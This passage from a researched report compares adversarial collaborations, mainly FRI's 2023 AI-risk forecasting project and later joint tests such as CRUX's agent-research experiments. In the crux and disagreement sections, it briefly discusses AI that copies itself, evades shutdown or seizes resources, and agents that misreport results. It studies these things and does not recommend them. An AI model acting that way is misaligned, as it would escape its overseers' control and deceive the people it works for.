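The evidence should at least be stronger than in the human study, because the team plans to keep collecting data until a Bayes factor reaches 10, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to about 91%. The Bayes factors against IIT's synchrony prediction in the human electrode data were all below 5. Electrodes that record single neurons should also answer some of both camps' complaints about blurred signals. The safeguard of using independent experimenters looks weaker than before, because the monkey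 experiments take place at Tononi's university and some of the mouse experiments at the Allen Institute, where Koch works, although Gibbons and colleagues describe the experimenters as unbiased.

In the first project's second human experiment, people miss some of the pictures, which directly addresses Dehaene's main complaint. The consortium has promised to report it in a separate paper. If the prefrontal cortex responds just as strongly to the pictures people miss as to the ones they see, GNWT's supporters will find that harder to explain than the lack of a response when a picture disappears.

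## AI risk (2023): forecasters and domain experts on the chance of catastrophe

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, tried the parts of adversarial collaboration that need no experiment. It had people who disagreed about the danger argue for eight weeks and look for events that could happen by 2030 and ought to change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

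The dispute came out of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had run the year before. The tournament involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, according to FRI and Hadshar. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for worrying about AI, and the 2023 project partly tested that suspicion.

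### Recruiting the two groups

FRI chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament as its 11 sceptics. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and FRI looked for people who had explained their forecasts well. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

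Recruiting this way made the gap look larger than the one between the two professions. A superforecaster who thought the risk was 5% would not have qualified as a sceptic. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median started at 250 times the sceptics', although the question had changed slightly. The new question was about "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or annual world economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

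Participants could be paid for three to ten hours a week, and some worked more without pay. The sceptics had more exposure to the other side's case than the concerned group did. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

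Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might divide them. The table shows each group's forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
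| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but little of this change came from the arguments. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing mistake.

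At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other's case was close to what the other group had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that misunderstanding does not explain the dispute, but later in the same report they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

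### Scoring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. All but one would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the risk if the event did not happen, since the two risks, weighted by the likelihood of each case, must average to the person's overall forecast.

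Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 3%, thinks a crux has a 15% chance of happening, and would raise the risk to 10% if it did. Then:

*3% = (15% × 10%) + (85% × risk if it does not happen)*

The first bracket is 1.5%, so the second must also be 1.5%. The risk if the event does not happen is therefore 1.5%/0.85, or about 1.8%.

The "value of information" is FRI's measure of how much an answer would move one person. It is the same quantity as the expected information gain that the automated system for testing theories of categorisation used to choose its experiments. In this example, the person's uncertainty about the catastrophe is 0.194 bits before the answer and averages 0.179 bits after it, so the crux removes about 8% of the uncertainty. FRI reports this percentage as the crux's score, where 100% would mean knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

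The score accounts for how likely an event is. If the same person gave another event a 0.1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk to 50% if it happened, that event would remove only 0.8% of the uncertainty. FRI calls alarming events "red flags", and most of them make poor cruxes because nobody expects them to happen.

A second measure, the "value of discrimination", estimates how much learning the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. In FRI's invented example of a nearly perfect score, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would nearly agree on the risk. FRI hoped to find a real question like this.

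### The best cruxes

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap. The table shows this question and four others that mattered to at least one side. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not combine as they do in the example above.

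| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
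| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | None |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Gap widens by 10.3% |

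FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. The question about dangerous abilities was the best crux for 49 of them. The pair in the middle of the ranking were given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, the sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

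Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI's method of combining these forecasts gives 22%, and at that probability the gap should shrink by about one point on average. (Rosenberg and colleagues say 1.2 points, apparently because they applied a percentage from their logarithmic scale to the gap.) But Yael should expect no shrinkage, because at a 31.5% chance of the event, Yael's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one if they are consistent. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink by 1.8 points.

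The same logic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Questions score low for sceptics partly because their starting estimates are low, so the results do not show that near-term events are irrelevant to them. FRI also scored the questions one at a time and did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together.

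Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For superforecasters, that meant other superforecasters. For the concerned group, it meant researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One sceptic felt that alignment researchers think very differently, and was not sure why they should be worth following later if they were not convincing now. A typical sceptic gave the alignment question no weight, so it would widen the gap between the two groups' views.

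Some popular topics had little bearing on the forecasts. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast after learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% or more, or that the government required AI systems to be tested before release.

There is good reason to doubt that participants could predict their own reactions to new evidence, though. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, below their overall forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. They had also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention, one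 from 60% to 30%.

### A thousand years ahead

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
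| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The main point of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The agreement is real, but its extent depends on how one measures it. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the list of outcomes cut the ratio to about 5, and lengthening the period cut it to 1.3. In percentage points, widening the list increased the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduced it to 10. The two groups would still give very different probabilities to a policymaker who cares about this century.

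Different estimates of the risk did not necessarily lead to different advice about what to do. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies differently from a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

The groups also agreed that "powerful AI", able to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, would probably exist by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that machines would struggle with physical work, that companies would adopt AI slowly, and that people would react to early signs of danger. The concerned group thought that AI would speed up its own development and that many different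 goals could lead a capable system to seize resources or remove people who might interfere.

The two groups disagreed more fundamentally about how to reason about an unprecedented event. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. If there are five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the risk is about 3%. The concerned group thought survival would require a long chain of things to go right, which gives a risk of about 97% with the same numbers. Both calculations are correct. The dispute is over which outcome to treat as the default, and AI benchmarks can't directly resolve it.

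*Why They Disagree* (2025) also finds that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they differ on cause and effect and on predictions, rather than on morals. It used an algorithm to map arguments from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and suggests that this gives onlookers much of what FRI's project took months to produce. That is plausible for the arguments, but podcast guests rarely say what risk they would assign if a particular event happened. Those figures are the most unusual thing FRI collected, and FRI has published them with its code in a data package.

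### What was missing

Unlike the rivals in the laboratory cases, the participants ran no joint experiment, so they had no result to interpret. The Linda rivals could discover that both had been wrong about fillers, but here the only new evidence came from the news. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore find the lack of convergence unsurprising, since people who start from different views have little reason to change them after reading each other's comments. The project is a weak test of whether evidence changes rivals' minds, though it does better at testing the effect of discussion.

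FRI picked the participants for their forecasts, whereas Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi had spent decades building the theories they defended. FRI's staff wrote the report, which refers to the participants only by aliases. The participants had no published theories to protect, which should have made it easier for them to change their minds. They also didn't have to sign a joint conclusion or explain publicly why the other side was wrong.

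The project was stricter than most laboratory collaborations in that each participant estimated the chance of catastrophe, and also what their estimate would be if a given event happened. The rivals in the consciousness collaboration agreed on which results would count against a theory, but never said how much.

### Checks since 2023

Most of the 2023 questions will not have answers until 2030, so nobody can score them yet. FRI has scored part of the earlier tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

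Their record on AI was worse. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. It happened in 2025, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, says that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that occurred. Longterm Wiki adds that the experts were 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. If that means they gave the results 2.5 times the probability, their figure was still only about 24%, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress.

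This counts against the sceptics' argument that AI development takes longer than people expect. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because both groups in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century. The scores also cover all 169 people in the tournament. FRI drew the sceptics from that tournament but recruited the concerned group separately. Rosenberg and colleagues had left open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in a forecast about 2100. Most evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less.

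According to its *About FRI* page, FRI uses adversarial collaboration to study the future of AI and also sets up panels of experts and skilled forecasters to predict AI progress.

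## How often rivals changed their views, and which disputes were settled

The Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone in its AI-risk project for a forecast at the start and another at the end, so anyone can see how much each person's forecast changed. Hardly any other adversarial collaboration has done this. Most evidence about changed views comes from what rivals said afterwards, and only one study has collected these accounts systematically.

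### What participants remembered

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. Three of the 29 had been arbiters. When asked whether either side had shifted its prior beliefs by the end, ten people (34%) reported a change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave a complicated answer.

The question covered both sides at once, so 34% is not the share who changed their own minds. People who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the rival had moved towards them. Five thought the rival had not moved far enough. Nobody said the results fitted the rival's view better than their own.

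These answers are lopsided. A result that favours one side goes against the other, so a fair sample of frank people should include about as many losers as winners. If winners and losers had been equally likely to reply and to admit where they stood, the chance that all five would be winners would be 1 in 32, or higher if some of them worked on the same project. Either the losers did not reply, or they did not think they had lost. Isch and colleagues consider both explanations but have no way to choose between them.

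Everyone who replied came from a project that had published a paper or nearly had. Isch and colleagues knew of one project in which the rivals had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had left a collaboration unfinished replied. If none of the 58 people who didn't reply would have reported a change, the share falls from 34% to 11%, and if all of them would have, it rises to 78%. None of the 87 came from projects that collapsed without leaving a trace.

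Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would collaborate with a rival again, though nine of those would need the right rival or question. Nobody rated the work as worse than their other research. The same caution applies to these answers, because people who had walked out might have responded differently.

The "complicated" answers are more informative than the percentages. One participant objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science". Another said that both sides had shifted but admitted that the team should have measured this and had not. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not called for it, because both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand. This is a good defence, since a result that is equally probable under two theories should not change either rival's view. A survey can't be used to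 judge whether rivals were stubborn or sensible unless it compares their answers with their results.

Many participants did become more sceptical of behavioural science in general, because they had seen how easily a team can design an experiment that supports its own argument. Arbiters saw this most clearly, since they watched each side propose the study it would have run alone.

### Fifteen projects compared

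In the table, "agreement on the facts" means that the rivals accepted the same account of what happens and when, even if they still explained it differently.

| Project | Dispute about | Who held the data | Whose predictions came true | Agreement on the facts | Evidence of changed views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting (1988) | Conflicting results | Research assistants at two universities | Each side's, under its own instructions | Yes | Separate written comments |
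| Linda problem (2001) | Cause of an effect | Arbiter | Each side's, in half the key tests | Partly | Separate discussions |
| Remote staring (1995–2006) | Whether an effect exists | The rivals | Each rival's own twice, then the sceptic's | No | Joint papers and interviews |
| Expert intuition (2009) | When to trust experts | No new data | None recorded | Yes, on the conditions | Joint paper, Kahneman's recollection |
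| Eye movements (2014) | Whether an effect exists | The sceptics | Mostly the sceptics' | No | Separate discussions |
| Working memory (2016–2020) | Competing theories | The rivals' laboratories | Some of each side's | Yes, on the test scores | Joint written account |
| Facial feedback (2022) | Whether an effect exists | 26 research groups | The advocates', in two tasks of three | Yes, that posing a smile can help | Joint paper |
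| Happiness (2023) | Conflicting results | One of the rivals | The joint guess, roughly | Yes, on average happiness | Concessions in the joint paper |
| Gender bias (2023) | Readings of the literature | Published studies | None recorded | Yes, in six domains | Joint paper |
| AI risk (2023) | Size of a future risk | No new data | Mostly not due until 2030 | No | Forecasts before and after |
| Political rigidity (2025) | Size of a group difference | Neutral moderator | Neither side's clearly | Yes, on the sizes | Joint paper with two verdicts |
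| Academic freedom (2025) | Students' motives | Joint team with a referee | Some of each side's | Mostly | Joint paper |
| Consciousness (2025) | Competing theories | Neutral consortium | Some of each side's | Partly | Separate discussions |
| Minority faces (2026) | Cause of an effect | Joint team | The proponents' | Mostly | Confidence before and after |
| Algorithmic Idealism (2026) | A theory's core | No data | None | No | Joint evaluation |

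The rivals agreed on most of the facts in nine projects and on some of them in two others. No camp gave up its main theory. Miriam Erez came closest to doing so, in the goal-setting project.

Only two projects measured confidence before and after. The two camps' confidence converged in the minority-faces project of Mellers and colleagues. Forecasts barely moved in the AI-risk project, where participants had discussions but no new results to consider. The projects also differed in subject, length and the kind of people who took part, so comparing them doesn't show that data change minds better than discussion does.

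Measuring how much rivals changed their views would take a few minutes. Organisers of projects in which many independent teams analyse the same data have done it with one question. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports the answers of teams that examined whether religious people report greater well-being. After their analysis, 45% of teams found the idea more plausible, 10% found it less plausible, and 45% did not change. The share who thought it likely rose from 74% to 95%. Most teams had believed it from the start, so they mainly became surer, and the question had only four possible answers, which hides small changes. Most adversarial collaborations have still recorded less than this.

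Agreement on one fact can also leave a related dispute unresolved. The minority-faces rivals tested whether people overestimate a group more when it is a minority in their own community. Their joint experiments did not address why people overestimate minorities at all, which Kardosh and Sklar were debating with other researchers early in 2026, a few months before the joint result appeared. In those researchers' model, people adjust what they see towards a prior belief that a minority makes up between 0% and 50% of the total. The estimate is a weighted average of the two, so people who see faces that are 45% Black should give estimates below 50%. But their estimates were significantly above 50%, which Kardosh and Sklar count as evidence that minority faces attract attention even when they are nearly half of the display.

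### Why some disputes were settled

The kind of dispute seems to matter most. Rivals did well when they had conflicting results and could look for a difference in their methods, as in the goal-setting and happiness projects. They did worse when they disagreed about the core of a theory. McQueen and Müller think that without an experiment it is "much harder to pry a theorist from their theory", and their own debate and the AI-risk project are consistent with this. But the working memory and consciousness rivals had plenty of experiments and also kept their theories, because each could revise a less central assumption instead.

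This reasoning is circular, though. Latham and Erez thought they were arguing about participation, and their dispute counted as procedural only after a difference in procedure turned out to explain it. Wiseman and Schlitz also had conflicting results and found differences in how they ran their sessions, but those differences did not explain the conflict. A proper test would have outsiders classify disputes before the rivals collect any data, and then see which ones are settled.

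Agreeing on the auxiliary assumptions first helped less than one might expect. The facial-feedback and political rigidity teams vetted every task or statement beforehand, and nobody on either team later rejected the measurements. The eye-movement rivals agreed on their procedure just as thoroughly, and the proponents did not blame it for the null result. Instead they appealed, not unreasonably, to the earlier studies. In other projects, the assumption that mattered was missing from the list, as with the filler items in the Linda problem, or a rival later withdrew it, as Dehaene did with the assumption that people notice when a picture disappears.

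Rivals can agree on a number for judging the evidence and still disagree about what the result means. The eye-movement rivals agreed on a threshold for the evidence, and their results passed it, but they still disagreed about whether the effect was real. Because the working memory groups had agreed on a scale, they did not argue about whether Logie's prediction had failed, but they did argue about what the failure meant. The rigidity team declined to set a threshold and published a case for each side. None of the three projects set a figure for how far each rival should change their view given the result. The INTREPID consortium has asked for something similar by recording each theorist's confidence in each prediction.

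These projects don't show whether it helps to have a neutral person hold or analyse the data. Neutral people did so in the Linda, rigidity and consciousness projects, and the rivals reached full agreement on the facts in only one of them. The rivals agreed in the happiness project, where Killingsworth analysed his own data, and in the working memory project, where the groups tested people in their own laboratories. But Mellers and colleagues had recommended an arbiter where the theoretical differences are deep, so the hardest disputes are the most likely to have one. This comparison would therefore make arbiters look useless even if they helped.

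Putting a neutral party in charge of the data stops either side from blaming the result on the other's bias. The eye-movement sceptics left that objection open by testing the students themselves. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that she had blinded herself to the experimental conditions before analysing the data and writing up the results, so that neither side could suspect her of favouring the other.

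Another possible explanation is that rivals agree when the result leaves part of each side's case intact. Latham's and Erez's data both stood, Kahneman's plateau held up among unhappy people, and the critics of facial feedback saw the pen task fail again. The eye-movement proponents got no such partial support.

Kahneman also found that all three of his experimental collaborations, on regret, the Linda problem and loss aversion (the last with a group of British economists), gave messy results in which both sides had made wrong predictions. This disappointed him at the time, but he later decided that when neither rival is likely to concede, it may be best for both to be wrong.

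Fifteen projects are too few to separate these explanations, because five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations. Several conditions also go together, since disputes over theory tend to have neutral laboratories, separate discussions and predictions that depend on many assumptions. The first explanation has the most support and the fourth has the least, but a few more projects could reverse that order.

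### Whether onlookers move

Kahneman expected little change in the rivals' own views. He cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, in which people guessed which suicide notes were genuine and were then told how well they had done. Even after the experimenters explained that the feedback had been a mix-up, people who had been told they were good at the task still thought of themselves as more empathetic. Kahneman admitted that he also struggled to change his beliefs. He publicly retracted his chapter on behavioural priming after the evidence for it collapsed, but could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result.

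Kahneman predicted that the consciousness theorists would go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. Ferrante and colleagues say that one aim of the project was to give theorists the means to change their minds. Kahneman was mostly right, though both camps accepted that at least one of their predictions had failed. He did change his own view somewhat, giving up the claim that average happiness stops rising with income.

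He thought that the rivals' stubbornness was "immaterial" as long as onlookers noticed which theory was failing. Experiments on readers suggest that a concession matters more than he thought. Eriksson and Simpson (*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, 2013) asked Americans recruited online to imagine a striking finding and a later report that contradicted it. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that they then assigned to the original finding.

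| What readers learned about the contradictory report | Study 1 (96 people) | Study 2 (182 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Different journal, original authors silent | 78.9 | 58.6 |
| Same journal, original authors silent | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| Different journal, original authors concede | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| Same journal, original authors concede | 16.4 | 13.9 |

When the report appeared in a different journal, a concession lowered belief by about 37 points in both studies. But the stories were invented, and all participants read the versions with a concession last, an order that may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

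A third study measured how strongly 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science believed a real finding about wealth inequality. Their belief fell by 21 points when they learned that a failed replication had appeared in the same journal as the original, and by 9 when it had appeared in a lower-ranked one. Reading the details of both studies lowered it by another 11 to 14 points, wherever the replication had appeared.

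In a joint paper, the unwelcome result appears under the proponent's own name. If readers treat that as a concession, adversarial collaboration should persuade them better than a critique does. But proponents often use their separate discussion to explain the result away, which is closer to a denial. Nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to either kind of joint paper. The claim in American Scientist that the method can help repair trust in science also needs such a test.

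Rivals may overestimate how much conceding would hurt their reputations. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, scientists judged how a failed replication would affect either their own reputation or someone else's, and those judging their own expected more damage.

Researchers respond to new data by a fairly crude rule. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) described sets of four experiments on one theory to psychology researchers. The more of the four that were statistically significant, the more the researchers believed the theory. They believed it less if they suspected that someone had manipulated the analysis, but preregistering the replications made no difference. If an agreement between rivals also makes no difference to them,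 a joint study will influence them about as much as any other study with the same result.

The consciousness project is the best place to look for an effect on onlookers, because its organisers had them in mind. Anil Seth wrote in Nautilus that the main proponents were very unlikely to change their minds, and that this may not be a bad thing, because science thrives on a diversity of ideas. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes the benefit of such projects as evidence that helps other researchers decide which theory to believe or work on.

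Outside observers have also disagreed so far. One neuroscientist, in *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, concluded from the first results that IIT had not won but that its rival "certainly did worse". The signatories of the open letter against IIT, 124 of them according to The New York Times (2025), thought the experiment had not lived up to its claims. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the field's main scientific association, argue in *Neuron* that the grand theories have not proved their worth.

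Surveys cannot yet show whether opinion in the field has shifted. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* cites one from 2018 and 2019 in which almost half of the consciousness scientists who answered called IIT probably or definitely promising. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, published in 2026, 39% of researchers, and 41% of those with expertise in consciousness, chose global workspace theory as one of the most promising. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how support for either theory changed. INTREPID has not published its results, so there is still time to ask researchers how confident they are in its three theories, both now and after the results are out.

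## Which AI-risk disputes could be put to a joint test

The rivals in the earlier cases settled most when they disagreed about something they could measure, and least when they disagreed about the core of a theory. Some AI-risk disputes concern existing systems, and researchers could test those within months. Others concern systems that nobody has built yet, and nobody can test in time to act on the answer whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

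| Dispute | Possible joint test | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can current AI agents do open-ended research? | Give agents unpublished research questions and have experts grade the work | Months |
| Do current AI tools speed up researchers? | Have researchers do randomly chosen tasks with the tools and the rest without | Months |
| Do current agents misreport their results? | Give agents long tasks and check the logs | Months |
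| Will AI progress become three times as fast by 2029? | None now; rivals can agree on indicators | Years |
| Will AI that excels at AI research soon master other fields? | None now; one indicator is how much data a system needs to learn a new task | Years |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | None | Too late to help |

The dispute over whether AI speeds up researchers most resembles the one between Latham and Erez. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI tools slowed software developers in some cases. It also quotes a successful machine learning researcher who said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI does in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Both reports can be true if the tasks differ, so rivals could start by choosing the tasks together.

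Disputes about future systems are harder to test because the two sides interpret the same evidence differently. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a lack of general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer. Since each side can explain the evidence with an added assumption, an indicator is useful only if both say beforehand what it would mean.

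### What rivals did together in 2025 and 2026

Two widely read publications of April 2025 represent the main camps. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and then improve very quickly. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which any estimate of what AI can't do will be irrelevant.

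In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he and the five authors from the two camps revised until everyone accepted it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

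| Subject | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How well the scores predict usefulness at work |
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | When it will come: the three "AI 2027" authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon |
| Automated AI research | A secret surge in AI abilities would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause a surge or run into bottlenecks |
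| Making AI pursue human values | Unsolved, so current AI should not control critical systems | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
| Policy | Companies should disclose safety measures and accept independent audits | How urgent the problem is |

This agreement makes it harder to test which camp is right. Both expect AI to master the benchmarks, and neither would be surprised if AI in 2029 still could not reliably book a flight. Either outcome would be about equally likely under both views, so it would give little evidence for one over the other. The signatories recognised this problem and said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures early. As of October 2026, they do not appear to have published any such measures, and the camps do not appear to have made a public bet.

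Kapoor and Narayanan have meanwhile started running experiments with a wider group called CRUX. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduces this team of 17 researchers with "a range of expectations about the future of AI". They argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a company to train on, so they give agents long, messy tasks instead. Their first agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which needed a person to step in.

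Their next experiment came closer to a joint test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The researchers who wrote the originals then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

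Before the experiment, 12 collaborators predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors, but the agents debugged their computers and ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided. Seven of 11 expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but they dropped their most marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The agents failed mainly on judgement. They gave up promising ideas after small tests, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of the money for model use unspent.

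This was not an adversarial collaboration, however, because none of the "AI 2027" authors took part. The core team chose the questions and interpreted the logs, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The team recorded predictions but not how much a failure should change anyone's view. It has published the reviews and many of the logs, and invites adversarial collaborations on the follow-up studies.

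METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute also looked for indicators, in a survey of eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2023. The median was 20% for the specialists and 8% for the superforecasters. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

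Only the superforecasters would move to produce this convergence. Suppose everyone gives that test result a 25% chance. To keep their overall forecasts consistent, the superforecasters would have to drop to about 5% if it did not happen, while the specialists would stay near 20%. The gap would then widen to 15 points. These are medians from 18 people, so the calculation is rough, but it shows that the same indicator can bring rivals together or push them apart, depending on the result.

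AI Digest also ran a public forecasting survey for 2025, and analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The survey scores everyone on the same questions, but rivals did not negotiate those questions as a joint test.

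### An illustrative design

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are now speeding up AI research in a self-reinforcing way. In July 2026 the company Weco claimed "the first evidence of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. Its system rewrote the tools and instructions of an automated research program and kept the changes that scored better on benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that success on automatically scored tasks carries over to open-ended research. They also cite a working paper by Tom Cunningham and others at the Elasticity Institute, who consider what would happen if AI sped up only a narrow range of research tasks and call for more data.

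The proponents in this test should be people who think the loop has already started. The "AI 2027" team would be the wrong choice, because they signed a statement that research will not speed up dramatically before strong AGI.

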